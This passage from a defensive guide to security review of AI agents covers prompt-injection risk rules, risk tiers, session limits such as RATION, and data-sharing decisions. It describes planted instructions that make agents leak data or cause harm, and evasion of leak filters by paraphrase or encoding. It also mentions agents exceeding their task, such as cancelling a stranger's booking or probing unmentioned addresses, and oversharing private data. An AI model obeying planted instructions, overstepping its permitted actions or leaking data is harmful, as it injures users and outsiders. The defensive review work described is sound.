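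The reply makes the rule consistent, but applying it then depends heavily on what the reviewer thinks matters. Suppose an agent reads the web and posts on a public forum, but has no private data and touches no system important to its owner. A planted instruction could still make it libel someone in the company's name. The definition also covers only the user's security, whereas the agent in the gym-booking incident harmed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate usefully corrects the rule by recommending human oversight particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other people. A reviewer should treat A and C as a risky pair whenever C involves people outside the organisation.

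Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or lesser effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can also fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton, who is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, published the questions that the company's security team puts to every proposed agent in July 2026:

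1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is its blast radius, meaning the most damage it could do with the access it holds?
4. Can the security team see what it does, and tell its actions from the user's?

Clinton measures blast radius by multiplying scope by severity. An agent that can reach one file has a smaller scope than one that can reach all the organisation's files, and an annoyance is less severe than a data leak. The answers help the reviewer find the conditions under which the agent would be acceptable, rather than giving it a pass or a fail. Clinton sets those conditions by a principle close to least privilege.

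Clinton's advice to move quickly with an agent that reads nothing untrusted is a shortcut. It overlooks mistakes and unintended initiative, and it depends on the answer to the first question, which is often wrong. Even a company's own logs may contain outsiders' words, because logs commonly record what visitors typed into a form or login box.

Unintended initiative may be a growing concern. After two days with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model released in June, Willison (2026) concluded that "relentlessly proactive" described it best. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits the behaviour of Anthropic's outage agent. The questions about actions and blast radius would catch much of this risk, but only if the reviewer continues past the first question.

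| Rule | What the reviewer checks | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's lethal trifecta | Private data, untrusted content and external communication together | Open to data theft or not | Damage without theft, mistakes, unintended initiative, the size of the loss |
| Meta's Agents Rule of Two | Untrustworthy inputs, sensitive access, and power to change or communicate, in one session | Autonomous or supervised | Mistakes, harm to outsiders from A and C alone, the size of the loss |
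| Clinton's four questions | Untrusted content, actions and identity, blast radius, visibility | Conditions for approval | A fixed threshold, and non-attack risks if the reviewer takes the shortcut |

### When an agent needs all three properties

McKerchar thinks the agents people want fall inside the trifecta because they read the user's data, take in outside information and then act on it. McKerchar says pilot projects fail when security teams constrain an agent until it is no longer useful, and calls the risk "the architectural cost of usefulness". Sophos sells some of the controls the article recommends, but the argument is hard to dismiss because an assistant that answers email has all three properties by nature, as does the hotel agent.

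If nearly every useful agent fails the trifecta and Rule of Two checks, the results don't help a reviewer decide which agent to look at first. The two rules are still useful for finding a property that an agent can do without.

Splitting the work between sessions often solves the problem. One session could search hotel websites without access to the mailbox and pass on only the date, capacity and price. A second session would have access to the mailbox but never open a web page. Willison describes a similar design from a paper by researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and elsewhere, in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. An instruction planted in a file can make that answer wrong, but it cannot be passed on in a yes or no. The split protects the hotel agent only partly, because the session with the mailbox still has to read the hotel's emailed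 reply.

Blast radius is the better guide for agents that still have all three properties. An agent that could leak a speaker's travel dates and one that could leak the payroll both fail the Rule of Two, but the second deserves more attention. It therefore works best to apply the Rule of Two first, to see which combinations exist, and then rank the agents that fail using Clinton's questions.

This first pass is unlikely to be very precise. Willison, Meta and Clinton argue from how prompt injection works and from individual cases, and none reports how well their rule separates harmful agents from harmless ones. McKerchar concedes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, but also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

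### What the first pass decides

The first pass sends each agent to one of three places.

*Fast approval* suits an agent with a complete register entry and no more than two of Meta's properties in any session. If it reads untrusted content, it should be unable to message outsiders or change anything in their systems. Its worst plausible mistake should be easy to correct, and its actions should appear in a searchable log. An agent that summarises public web pages would qualify if it has no private data and cannot fill in forms.

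An agent needs a *full review* if it has all three properties and needs them, if it reads untrusted content and can affect outsiders, or if it could make a serious mistake even without an attacker. For example, an agent that emails payslips reads only internal data, but it could send a payslip to the wrong person. The full review examines each of the agent's external actions in turn.

*Redesign* comes first when the agent has access its task does not need, or when nobody can complete its register entry. Removing a permission takes less effort than reviewing everything the agent could do with it.

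The hotel agent should go to redesign, because it does not need to read or delete the events manager's other mail. It would have much less to leak if it had its own mailbox. It would still read strangers' emails and send replies, so it would then go to full review.

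## Giving each external action a risk tier

In a full review, the reviewer gives each line of the action register a risk tier. Without tiers, two reviewers may treat the same kind of email differently, and the agent's owner cannot tell why one action needs approval and another does not.

In their Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected components, and unclear accountability. Most of the document lists controls for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. These include classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and applying safeguards to match. The agencies define no levels for these, so each organisation has to write its own scales. They do insist that designers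 or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

### Rating an action on four scales

The risk of an external action also depends on who it can reach, so the table below adds external exposure as a fourth scale. Three levels per scale are probably enough, because reviewers rarely have the evidence to tell a 6 from a 7 on a finer scale.

| Scale | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
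|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A speaker gets the wrong date | A supplier sees a competitor's quote | A stranger gets the payroll, or a regulator gets a false statement |
| Likelihood | The agent follows a fixed procedure and reads only what staff wrote | The agent chooses some steps, or reads mail from known outsiders | The agent plans its own steps and reads whatever strangers send |
| Reversibility | The organisation can undo it alone, such as moving a delivery back | Undoing it costs money or needs an outsider's help, such as cancelling a paid booking | Nobody can undo it, such as an email that someone has read |
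| External exposure | One business partner under contract | A named outsider, such as a speaker | Anyone, such as readers of a public post or the owner of an address the model chose |

Impact should reflect the worst plausible outcome, for outsiders as well as for the organisation. IMDA suggests considering how much error the task can tolerate, how many business processes depend on the agent, and whether it keeps sensitive data in memory between sessions.

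Likelihood is the hardest to rate, because few organisations know how often their agents go wrong. IMDA lists factors that raise it, including greater autonomy, a more complex task and several agents interacting, but does not quantify their effect. Rating likelihood over a month instead of per action helps, because agents act so often. If one email in a thousand goes to the wrong person, an agent that sends 2,000 a month has about an 86% chance of making that mistake at least once in a month.

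Reversibility depends on who can undo the action and how soon anyone notices. The agent in the gym incident could cancel a stranger's reservation but could not restore it. At Dayos, the firm that automated its IT requests, a reviewer audits a sample of the fully automated requests every two weeks, so a reversible error could go uncorrected for two weeks or longer. IMDA adds that a change becomes harder to reverse once it creates obligations, for example when an agent enters into a contract. A refund may return a deposit but leave the contract in force.

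A reviewer can easily count external exposure twice. IMDA lists access to outside systems as a factor in impact, because the agent can leak data to them or disrupt them, and as a factor in likelihood, because attacks can come in through them. To avoid double counting, the reviewer can consider who writes the content the agent reads when rating likelihood, and who receives what the agent sends when rating exposure.

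### Turning the ratings into a tier

Many risk registers rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. The result looks precise, but the scales are ordinal, so the numbers show only order, not amount. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity". Replacing those words with 3 and 1 does not make the multiplication valid.

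When a risk score is impact multiplied by likelihood, the numbers assigned to the levels can change which action ranks as riskier. Suppose action A has high impact and low likelihood, while action B is medium on both. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, A scores 3 and B scores 4. If they are numbered 1, 3 and 10, which keeps their order, A scores 10 and B scores 9.

Multiplication also makes very different risks look equal. A payroll leak that would cost £500,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each month has an expected monthly cost of £5,000. An agent that sends five wrong dates a month, at £20 each, costs £100 a month. Both score 3, because the leak has high impact and low likelihood, while the wrong dates have low impact and high likelihood. Adding the ratings doesn't help, since both would score 4.

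A rule that never treats the ratings as quantities is better. The rule below uses four tiers, one for each triage outcome: allow (tier 1), allow with limits (tier 2), require approval (tier 3) and refuse (tier 4).

1. Impact sets the starting tier. Low impact starts in tier 1, medium in tier 2 and high in tier 3.
2. An action of medium or high impact moves up one tier if its likelihood or exposure is high.
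3. An action that nobody can undo goes no lower than tier 2, or tier 3 if its impact is medium or high.

An organisation may want to set these boundaries differently, and it can do so openly, whereas using a multiplied score would hide the same judgement in the numbers.

The third step sets a minimum tier for irreversible actions whatever their likelihood, because a low likelihood is usually a guess and can suddenly become wrong. Clinton draws a similar lesson from the outage agent, which began to seek fixes after a model upgrade, and recommends limiting access and actions instead of relying on what today's model seems unable to do. If a team guesses wrong about a reversible action, it can undo the first few errors and raise the tier, but the first error with an irreversible action may be serious.

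IMDA is stricter about irreversible actions and suggests human approval for all of them, such as permanent deletions, payments and sending communications. An agent that sends 200 routine confirmations a day would then need 200 approvals a day, which would lead to the inattentive approvals that IMDA warns about. Tier 2 seems a better minimum for irreversible actions with low impact.

### How published schemes rate the same actions

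Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts whole AI systems, not single actions, into three tiers before deployment. Low-tier systems only read and summarise, handle only low-risk data, or are easy to reverse. Moderate-tier systems analyse internal business data or use tools within a defined workflow. A system is High if it can act on sensitive records, work across important systems without human oversight, or do things that are hard to reverse. High-tier systems need human oversight, a yearly review and a tested off switch.

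A system belongs to a tier if it meets any one of that tier's conditions, so it can fit more than one tier. An agent that handles only low-risk data but sends messages it cannot retract is both Low and High. The sensible reading is that the highest matching tier applies.

Stanford also puts each system into one of three deployment categories. An individual agent works for one person under that person's credentials, and the main risk is a data leak. An internal workflow agent acts on the university's own systems, often with elevated privileges, so one error can repeat at scale. An external-facing agent deals directly with outsiders, and its mistakes can lead to legal claims. The hotel agent falls between two categories, because it uses the events manager's account but writes to outsiders. The external-facing category suits it better because agents in that category must disclose that they are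 AIs, a control that is easy to forget when people are focused on attackers.

Amazon's cloud business takes a different approach in AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. It distinguishes agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person, and defines four scopes. AWS illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

- In Scope 1, the agent looks up free times and a person books the meeting.
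- In Scope 2, it proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves.
- In Scope 3, a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back.
- In Scope 4, the agent notices from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot without anyone asking.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, objects that the scopes mix the power to read or write with autonomy. The criticism is fair because AWS defines the two separately but its scopes raise them together, from none to full. An agent that only reads but runs all day without supervision therefore has no clear place. Huang also objects to the name of Scope 1, "No Agency", because a read-only agent still decides what to look up and can gather sensitive data.

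Huang instead proposes a grid with three levels of data access (read-only, write-only, or both) and three levels of autonomy. It scores each dimension separately, then multiplies the ordinal scores. A fraud-detection agent that only reads but needs no approval scores 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent that writes only with approval scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang argues in the same article that the fraud-detection agent is less risky. The grid also leaves out reversibility, so a change to a test server and an email to a regulator both count as writing.

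IMDA offers factors to weigh and a list of points at which to require approval, but no tiers. Companies in its case studies, including Dayos, built their own. The pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels of agency to decide how much review an agent gets. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, and those at the middle levels need an impact assessment. For the highest, MSD is building software that enforces its policies while the agent runs.

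The table applies the schemes to three actions from the hotel example, assuming that a person sets the task and the agent then acts without asking again.

| Action | Five Eyes guidance | Stanford | AWS | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the hotel's web page | Human checkpoint | Low, if the agent holds only low-risk data | Scope 1 | Lighter, because it only reads, though the open web makes attacks likelier |
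| Moving a delivery to another day | No approval if the impact is low | Low or Moderate, depending on the data | Scope 3 | Lighter, because it is easy to reverse |
| Emailing the speaker | Approval, because it is hard to reverse | High, with approval | Scope 3 | Approval, because it is irreversible |

AWS treats the delivery and the email alike because reversibility does not affect its scopes. The scopes also depend on controls such as human approval, so the agent drops to Scope 2 if a person approves the email before it goes out, although the email itself is no less risky. A scope describes an agent after somebody has decided how closely to supervise it, so it is not much help in making that decision. It is more useful for deciding how to monitor the agent, since a Scope 4 agent may act when nobody knows it is running.

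Sources disagree most about requesting a web page. AWS and Stanford put it in the lowest risk tier, while ASD's ACSC lists network egress alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records as actions where errors are serious enough to need a human checkpoint. Taken literally, the agencies' advice would make a browsing agent useless, but their concern is valid because a page request can carry private data out. The right tier therefore depends on what the agent has already read.

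### Sequences of actions

Giving an action a single tier assumes that it carries the same risk whenever it happens. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but payroll information has left the company. The first pass, with the Rule of Two, would catch this combination in one agent but could miss it across three.

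Session-level classification rates each action in light of what has already happened in the session, including what other agents did. The simplest version gives every outward action the impact of the most sensitive data read so far. At the start of a session, when the hotel agent holds nothing private, a request for a web page has low impact and leaves nothing to undo, so it falls into tier 1. After the agent has read the event budget, the same request could leak the budget to a stranger. Its impact is then at least medium and nobody could undo the leak, so it belongs in tier 3 or above. Keeping the budget out of the browsing session would spare a reviewer from having to approve every page.

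The tier of the email to the speaker also depends on which mailbox the agent sends it from. If the mailbox holds only event details, the email has low impact but nobody can recall it, so it falls into tier 2, and a list of permitted speakers is a suitable limit. If the agent uses the events manager's full mailbox, the email could carry anything to anyone, so the rule puts it in tier 4.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm when repeated. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to restart a service. An instruction planted in a log makes the agent restart the service repeatedly, which keeps it down even though every restart was permitted. A session therefore also needs overall limits, such as a maximum number of emails or a cap on total spending.

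Software can track a session automatically. Chen and colleagues built a checkpoint that every action must pass before it takes effect. When an agent looks up a contact, the checkpoint records the phone number and can recognise it later in the body of an email, even if a different agent wrote it. The checkpoint doesn't rely on the agents to report where the number came from. On a public test set of 1,220 cases, it caught about 97% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with about 2% of safe ones.

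The checkpoint covers only actions that pass through it, so it would miss those of an employee's home-made agent. Matching is also easier for a phone number than for a sentence such as "salaries rose by 4%", which reveals payroll data without copying any of it. Chen and colleagues add a check on meaning for such cases, but this requires judgement, not just comparison.

A reviewer without such software can do part of this on paper. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every workflow to see where untrusted data could travel. Mapping outwards from the sensitive data in the same way would show the route from payroll to customer before anyone deploys the agents.

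### Risks to assume are present

The tiers are only as reliable as the ratings behind them, and reviewers tend to rate the dangers they happen to think of, so a standard list helps. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of ten risks for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). A cautious reviewer assumes that all ten are present and writes down a reason for each one that does not apply.

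| OWASP risk | What to check for an external action |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Could text that the agent reads redirect the action? |
| Tool misuse | Could the agent do damage with a tool it is meant to use? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | What else do the credentials behind the action permit? |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Could someone alter the connector after approval? |
| Unexpected code execution | Can the agent run code, and so send data without the listed tool? |
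| Memory and context poisoning | Could an earlier session have planted an instruction? |
| Insecure communication between agents | Could a forged message from another agent trigger the action? |
| Cascading failures | Which automated steps would follow a wrong action? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Could a persuasive explanation win approval for a harmful action? |
| Rogue agents | Would anyone notice if the agent concealed what it did? |

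Most of these affect the likelihood rating, but two can undermine the tiers themselves. An agent that can run any code it writes may be able to send data without the email tool, so that tool's tier offers little protection unless something else restricts the agent's network traffic. If an agent's explanations can mislead the people who approve its actions, tier 3 offers less protection than it appears to.

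The list covers the main dangers but doesn't show how common they are. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are "not theoretical" and cite a named incident for six of the ten. They cite none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or trust exploitation.

NIST does not yet have an overlay for AI agents that organisations using its catalogue of security controls could adopt. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST is developing several, and its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and multi-agent systems as two of five proposed use cases. The page was last updated on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The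 only overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, a different use case.

### Learning limits from past runs

Rating every tool by hand is slow, and a large organisation may have thousands of them. RATION, which Du and colleagues developed at the AI company Perplexity with two universities, automates part of the work.

1. A language model labels each tool according to whether it can write or execute, meaning that it changes data or contacts a third party. Other tools count as reading.
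2. RATION groups past requests into categories, such as scheduling. For each category it records which tools the agent used in harmless runs, and how many tool calls, write-or-execute calls and tokens a run took. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile, a level that only one past run in twenty exceeded.
3. When a new request arrives, a model picks the category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a recipient or a maximum payment.
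4. Ordinary software with fixed rules then checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list. If a run goes over a learned limit, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On the hardest set, DTap, attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack, 69.1% with RATION and 65.7% without. On the other three sets, RATION cut the attack success rate to 1.4% or less. A defence that only restricted the agent's tools stopped more attacks on DTap, with 11.2% succeeding, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

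Most of the protection came from the limits stated in the user's request, which cut successful attacks on the AgentDyn set from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered this to 5.9%, and adding the learned limits lowered it to 1.4%, but the learned limits also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms part of DTap, the learned limits stopped no further attacks. This is unsurprising, because stealing data may take only one email, which is rarely an unusual number.

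RATION did better against unusual persistence. In one test, agents requested a web page that did not exist. Without a defence, they did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as probing addresses nobody had mentioned. That rate fell to 0% with RATION and 25% with the best of the other defences. This makes RATION promising for agents that look for a way round an obstacle, as the one in the gym incident did.

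The results depend on clean records of harmless runs. Those runs came from the same test sets as the attacks, whereas a company's logs may include runs in which the agent did more than it should have and nobody noticed. Attackers who tailored their instructions to RATION succeeded in up to 15.7% of telecoms runs, compared with 6.4% for standard attacks. They mostly exploited the tool descriptions, and when Du and colleagues restored the trusted versions before each run, the rate fell to about 1%.

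RATION is an incomplete way to assign tiers. Its labels separate reading from writing, but a moved delivery and a letter to a regulator get the same label. It could supply session totals and some evidence about likelihood, but people still need to judge impact and reversibility.

### How much risk to accept

Organisations that agree on every tier can still disagree about whether to run the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may carry less risk.

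Clinton argues that a security chief's job is to make risk "legible and bounded", so that the organisation can knowingly accept the risks it can manage rather than wait forever for zero risk. Anthropic itself uses agents for much more than minor tasks. By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code changes that the company's staff and agents proposed. It works on temporary machines without access to production credentials, and a person reviews each change before it takes effect.

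Both sides have reasons for their position beyond the evidence. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when security teams approve them. The Five Eyes agencies write partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure can endanger the public. Nobody will blame the agencies if an events company decides not to start a project.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both recommend starting small and widening an agent's access as evidence builds up. The agencies also describe controls for high-stakes actions, including approval by several agents and a person, which would be unnecessary if organisations gave agents only low-risk work. Which agents the advice permits depends largely on whether "low-risk" refers to baseline or residual risk. The advice rules out most agents that email outsiders if it means baseline risk, but might allow Anthropic's coding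 agent if it means residual risk. The guidance does not settle this, but the residual reading fits its long list of controls better.

On that reading, Clinton's approach is more practical for most organisations, as long as a named person with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so. IMDA takes a similar view, leaving each organisation to decide whether its residual risk is tolerable. But an organisation can only accept risk on its own behalf, and the person whose gym reservation disappeared had not accepted any. Where an error would mainly harm outsiders and nobody could correct it, the Five Eyes agencies' caution is the better guide, and the action should stay in tier 3 or 4 even if the organisation is willing to take the risk.

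## Deciding which data may leave and who may receive it

A risk tier sets how closely to supervise an action, but two emails in the same tier can carry very different data. A reviewer must also decide what data the agent may send, to whom, for what purpose and on what terms. Changing any of these can change the decision. The hotel agent may send the hotel a list of speakers so that reception can check them in. It should not add the speakers' fees, copy in a rival hotel, let the hotel use the list for marketing, or send it to a hotel that keeps guest lists forever.

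### Classifying the data

Most organisations sort data by how much harm a disclosure would do. Four classes are common:

- *Public* data is anything the organisation has published, such as the conference programme.
- *Internal* data would do little harm outside, such as a draft timetable.
- *Confidential* data could harm the organisation or a person, such as speakers' fees and home addresses.
- *Restricted* data could do serious harm or has special legal protection, such as payroll, health details and passwords.

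Stanford sorts data into three classes and advises against putting data from the upper two into outside AI tools not covered by a university agreement. Even for the lowest class, it tells staff to consider whether they would mind the data becoming public.

These classes are easier to define than to apply. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends a catalogue that tags each file or field. A payroll database has columns to tag, but an office agent mostly reads emails, minutes and reports, which have no such structure. Until someone has sorted a mailbox, it is safest to give all of it the class of the most sensitive item it is likely to contain.

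The agent's own writing also needs a class, which may be higher than that of anything it read. Suppose a speaker mentions in separate emails that they are unavailable on Tuesdays, need a fridge in their room, and want a hotel near a hospital. An agent that summarises these requests for the hotel may write that the speaker is having medical treatment, which is health data and may be untrue. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents may infer sensitive details even when their purpose does not involve any. The AEPD also describes how a series of answers that each look harmless can together let someone reconstruct confidential information.

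As with session-level risk ratings, a summary should start in the highest class of any of its sources, and move to a higher class if it connects facts about a person that no source connected. If an agent reads widely, everything it writes will soon be classed as restricted, so it is better to give it less to read. AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list by asking the organiser instead of downloading the whole list.

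### Classifying the recipients

Recipients differ in what the organisation can make them do once they have the data.

| Recipient | What the organisation can enforce | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Contract terms on storage and training | Whether the terms cover everything in the agent's context |
| Contracted processor, such as a mailing service | Use only as instructed, deletion, audits | What the processor's own suppliers do |
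| Business partner or other known outsider | Whatever a confidentiality agreement covers | How they use the data and whether they pass it on |
| Unknown API | Nothing in practice | Who runs it, and in which country |
| The public | Nothing | Who has kept a copy |

The terms agreed with the model provider matter a great deal, because the provider receives the agent's whole context at every step. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator that supervises several global technology companies for the EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December 2026. The statement reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, and have now promised not to. Those promises cover private communications, so an organisation that wants to keep its budgets and contracts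 out of training data still needs to say so in its own agreement.

Terms can also change after approval. AEPD notes that online services often change their contracts unilaterally, and advises checking the terms throughout the life of the system. It also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf. An agent that signs up to an unknown API may therefore accept terms that nobody in the organisation has read.

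An address does not always show who will receive the data. A message to a group chat reaches every member, and a shared document also reaches people who join later. The ICO lists a lack of control over further sharing as one sign of a poorly implemented agent.

### Contextual integrity

Some decisions about sharing data depend on more than its class and recipient. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

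The theory describes a flow of data by five things: whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and the conditions under which it moves. The first is easy to forget. An agent may tell a speaker their own fee but not another speaker's, although both fees are confidential and the recipient is the same.

### How often agents overshare

Agents often break such norms even when no attacker is present. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to retrieve material and write to someone. In the standard setup, each task contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Across the nine models tested, the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

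Averaged over all nine models, about 23% of messages to external recipients contained something sensitive, compared with about 40% of messages to a superior. But some of the external leaks would be expensive, such as telling the other side in a negotiation the company's walk-away price. These rates are rough because there were only about 25 tasks for each kind of recipient and the models are now at least a year old.

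Fu and colleagues also found that models that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the fewest tasks but conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4, and there were exceptions. In messages to outsiders, for example, GPT-4.1 conveyed over 99% of the necessary items but leaked in only about 8% of tasks.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. It combined eight models with four frameworks (the software around the model) to make 12 agents. In one task, the agent worked for a recruiting coordinator and had to update an engineering manager on job candidates, using the wording of the source documents. GPT-6 Astra's email included a note that one candidate had disclosed a criminal record from 2017. The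 manager was entitled to know about the candidate's progress but not about the criminal record.

The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Both agents completed at least 97% of their tasks. The framework also affected the leak rate, which rose to 43.6% for Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw.

An organisation should not expect these rates in everyday use. Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing, and kept only the tasks that had already made another agent leak. They did not show the agents the privacy rules they used for scoring, so the results do not measure how much clear instructions would help. Some recipients were colleagues, as in the recruitment case, so not every leak was an external action.

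When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once rose from 32.5% after one run to 46% after five. If every task had been equally likely to leak on each run, the share would have reached about 86%. The leaks were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so repeated acceptance tests should cover the agent's real tasks, with realistic data.

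The type of data also made a large difference. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to be better at recognising information that looks secret than information that is private only because of who would receive it, and an events company handles a lot of the latter.

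### Data loss prevention and its limits

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect outgoing messages and files, and block or flag those that seem to contain sensitive data.

A tool can use patterns or labels to identify data that should not leave the organisation. To find a card number by its pattern, the tool might look for 16 digits in a row and then check that the last digit agrees with the others under a standard formula. A random number passes that check one time in ten, so the tool may also look for a nearby word such as "expires". A label is a tag, such as "confidential", that someone has attached to a file. The tool stops a labelled file from leaving, whatever it contains.

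Both methods work best when data leaves in the form the organisation stored it in, but agents often rewrite data. When an agent describes a labelled report in an email, the email has no label unless other software adds one. A paraphrase may contain no pattern to match, and a German translation will not match a list of English keywords. Encoding changes every character, so "salary" becomes "c2FsYXJ5" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text.

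Some evidence is available on how much this matters, though not for commercial DLP tools. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes hidden markers that identify a document if someone uploads it to an AI service. Rewriting the text defeated every embedding method. The paper argues that rewriting would be burdensome for a thief, who would have to run every stolen file through a model and might garble the contents. That burden offers little protection here, because an office agent paraphrases anyway.

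*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) similarly concludes that attackers get past filters for unsafe text by changing the formatting, script or language while keeping the meaning. The survey gives no failure rates. It recommends converting text to a standard form before checking it, and also checking the meaning and the action itself.

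Checks based on meaning can work well when the checker has a list of what to protect. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of the protected items in each task and used it to find leaks. Its findings matched a human reviewer's on 46 of 50 tasks. Most companies have no such list, and writing one for each recurring task may be more useful than adding patterns to a DLP tool. Software that tracks data through a session can also help.

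DLP is still worth having, since even the well-protected types of data leaked fairly often in these tests and a card number is easy to catch. But it works best on the data that agents already handle most carefully, and it would probably miss a speaker's travel plans. An organisation should not allow a risky flow merely because a DLP tool monitors it.

### Legal questions when personal data leaves

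The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and the UK has a similar law. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information. A reviewer should put any legal questions to the data protection officer before approving the action.

**What role does the recipient have?** A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. AEPD gives several examples. A service that only tells the agent its opening hours, and cannot link the request to anyone, has no role. A translation service that receives personal data is a processor and needs a contract that says so. An insurer that receives treatment costs from a clinic's agent is a controller in its own right. The hotel is probably one too, since it keeps guest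 records for its own purposes.

**Does the purpose cover this disclosure?** Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must have a specific purpose for using personal data and keep to uses compatible with it. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. "Booking rooms for confirmed speakers" is specific enough to test a disclosure against, but "supporting events" is not. The law also limits the data to what the purpose requires. The ICO's position is that possible future usefulness does not justify giving an agent access to data, although some of the people it consulted argued that agents work better with more context.

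Access should also end when the purpose it was granted for ends. *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, October 2026) reported that Spain's data protection regulator was urging users not to give agents permanent authorisations.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a legal safeguard, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract clauses. If no safeguard is in place, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing another. An agent that picks its own services could start a transfer that nobody planned. No one can check the safeguards for an unknown API, which is a good reason not to send it any personal data.

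If the agent starts sending personal data to new recipients, the organisation must tell the people whose data it is. It must also add any new categories of data, recipients and destination countries to its record of processing activities, which the GDPR requires. The action register from the first pass already contains most of this information.

That record lists categories, not individual disclosures. People can ask who has received their data, so the organisation also needs a log of what the agent sent, to whom and when. The log is another store of personal data, and the AEPD suggests keeping only what is essential, replacing names with codes and setting an expiry date.

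Outsiders who write to the organisation are easy to overlook. The Data Protection Commission says that people who message someone with a connected agent probably do not know about the agent. For example, if a speaker emails the events manager about an illness, the agent may pass that information to the model provider.

### A decision table

The table below gives a default for each class of data and type of recipient. *Redact* means removing whatever the recipient does not need, which is one way of allowing an action with limits.

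| Data | Model provider | Contracted processor | Known outsider | Unknown API | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Internal | Allow | Allow | Redact | Redact | Approve |
| Confidential | Allow | Redact | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Restricted | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

The defaults assume that the task needs the data and that suitable terms are in place. If the task does not need the data, the agent should not send it to anyone. A model provider or processor without suitable terms belongs in the "unknown API" column. Passwords and access keys should never appear in anything the agent writes.

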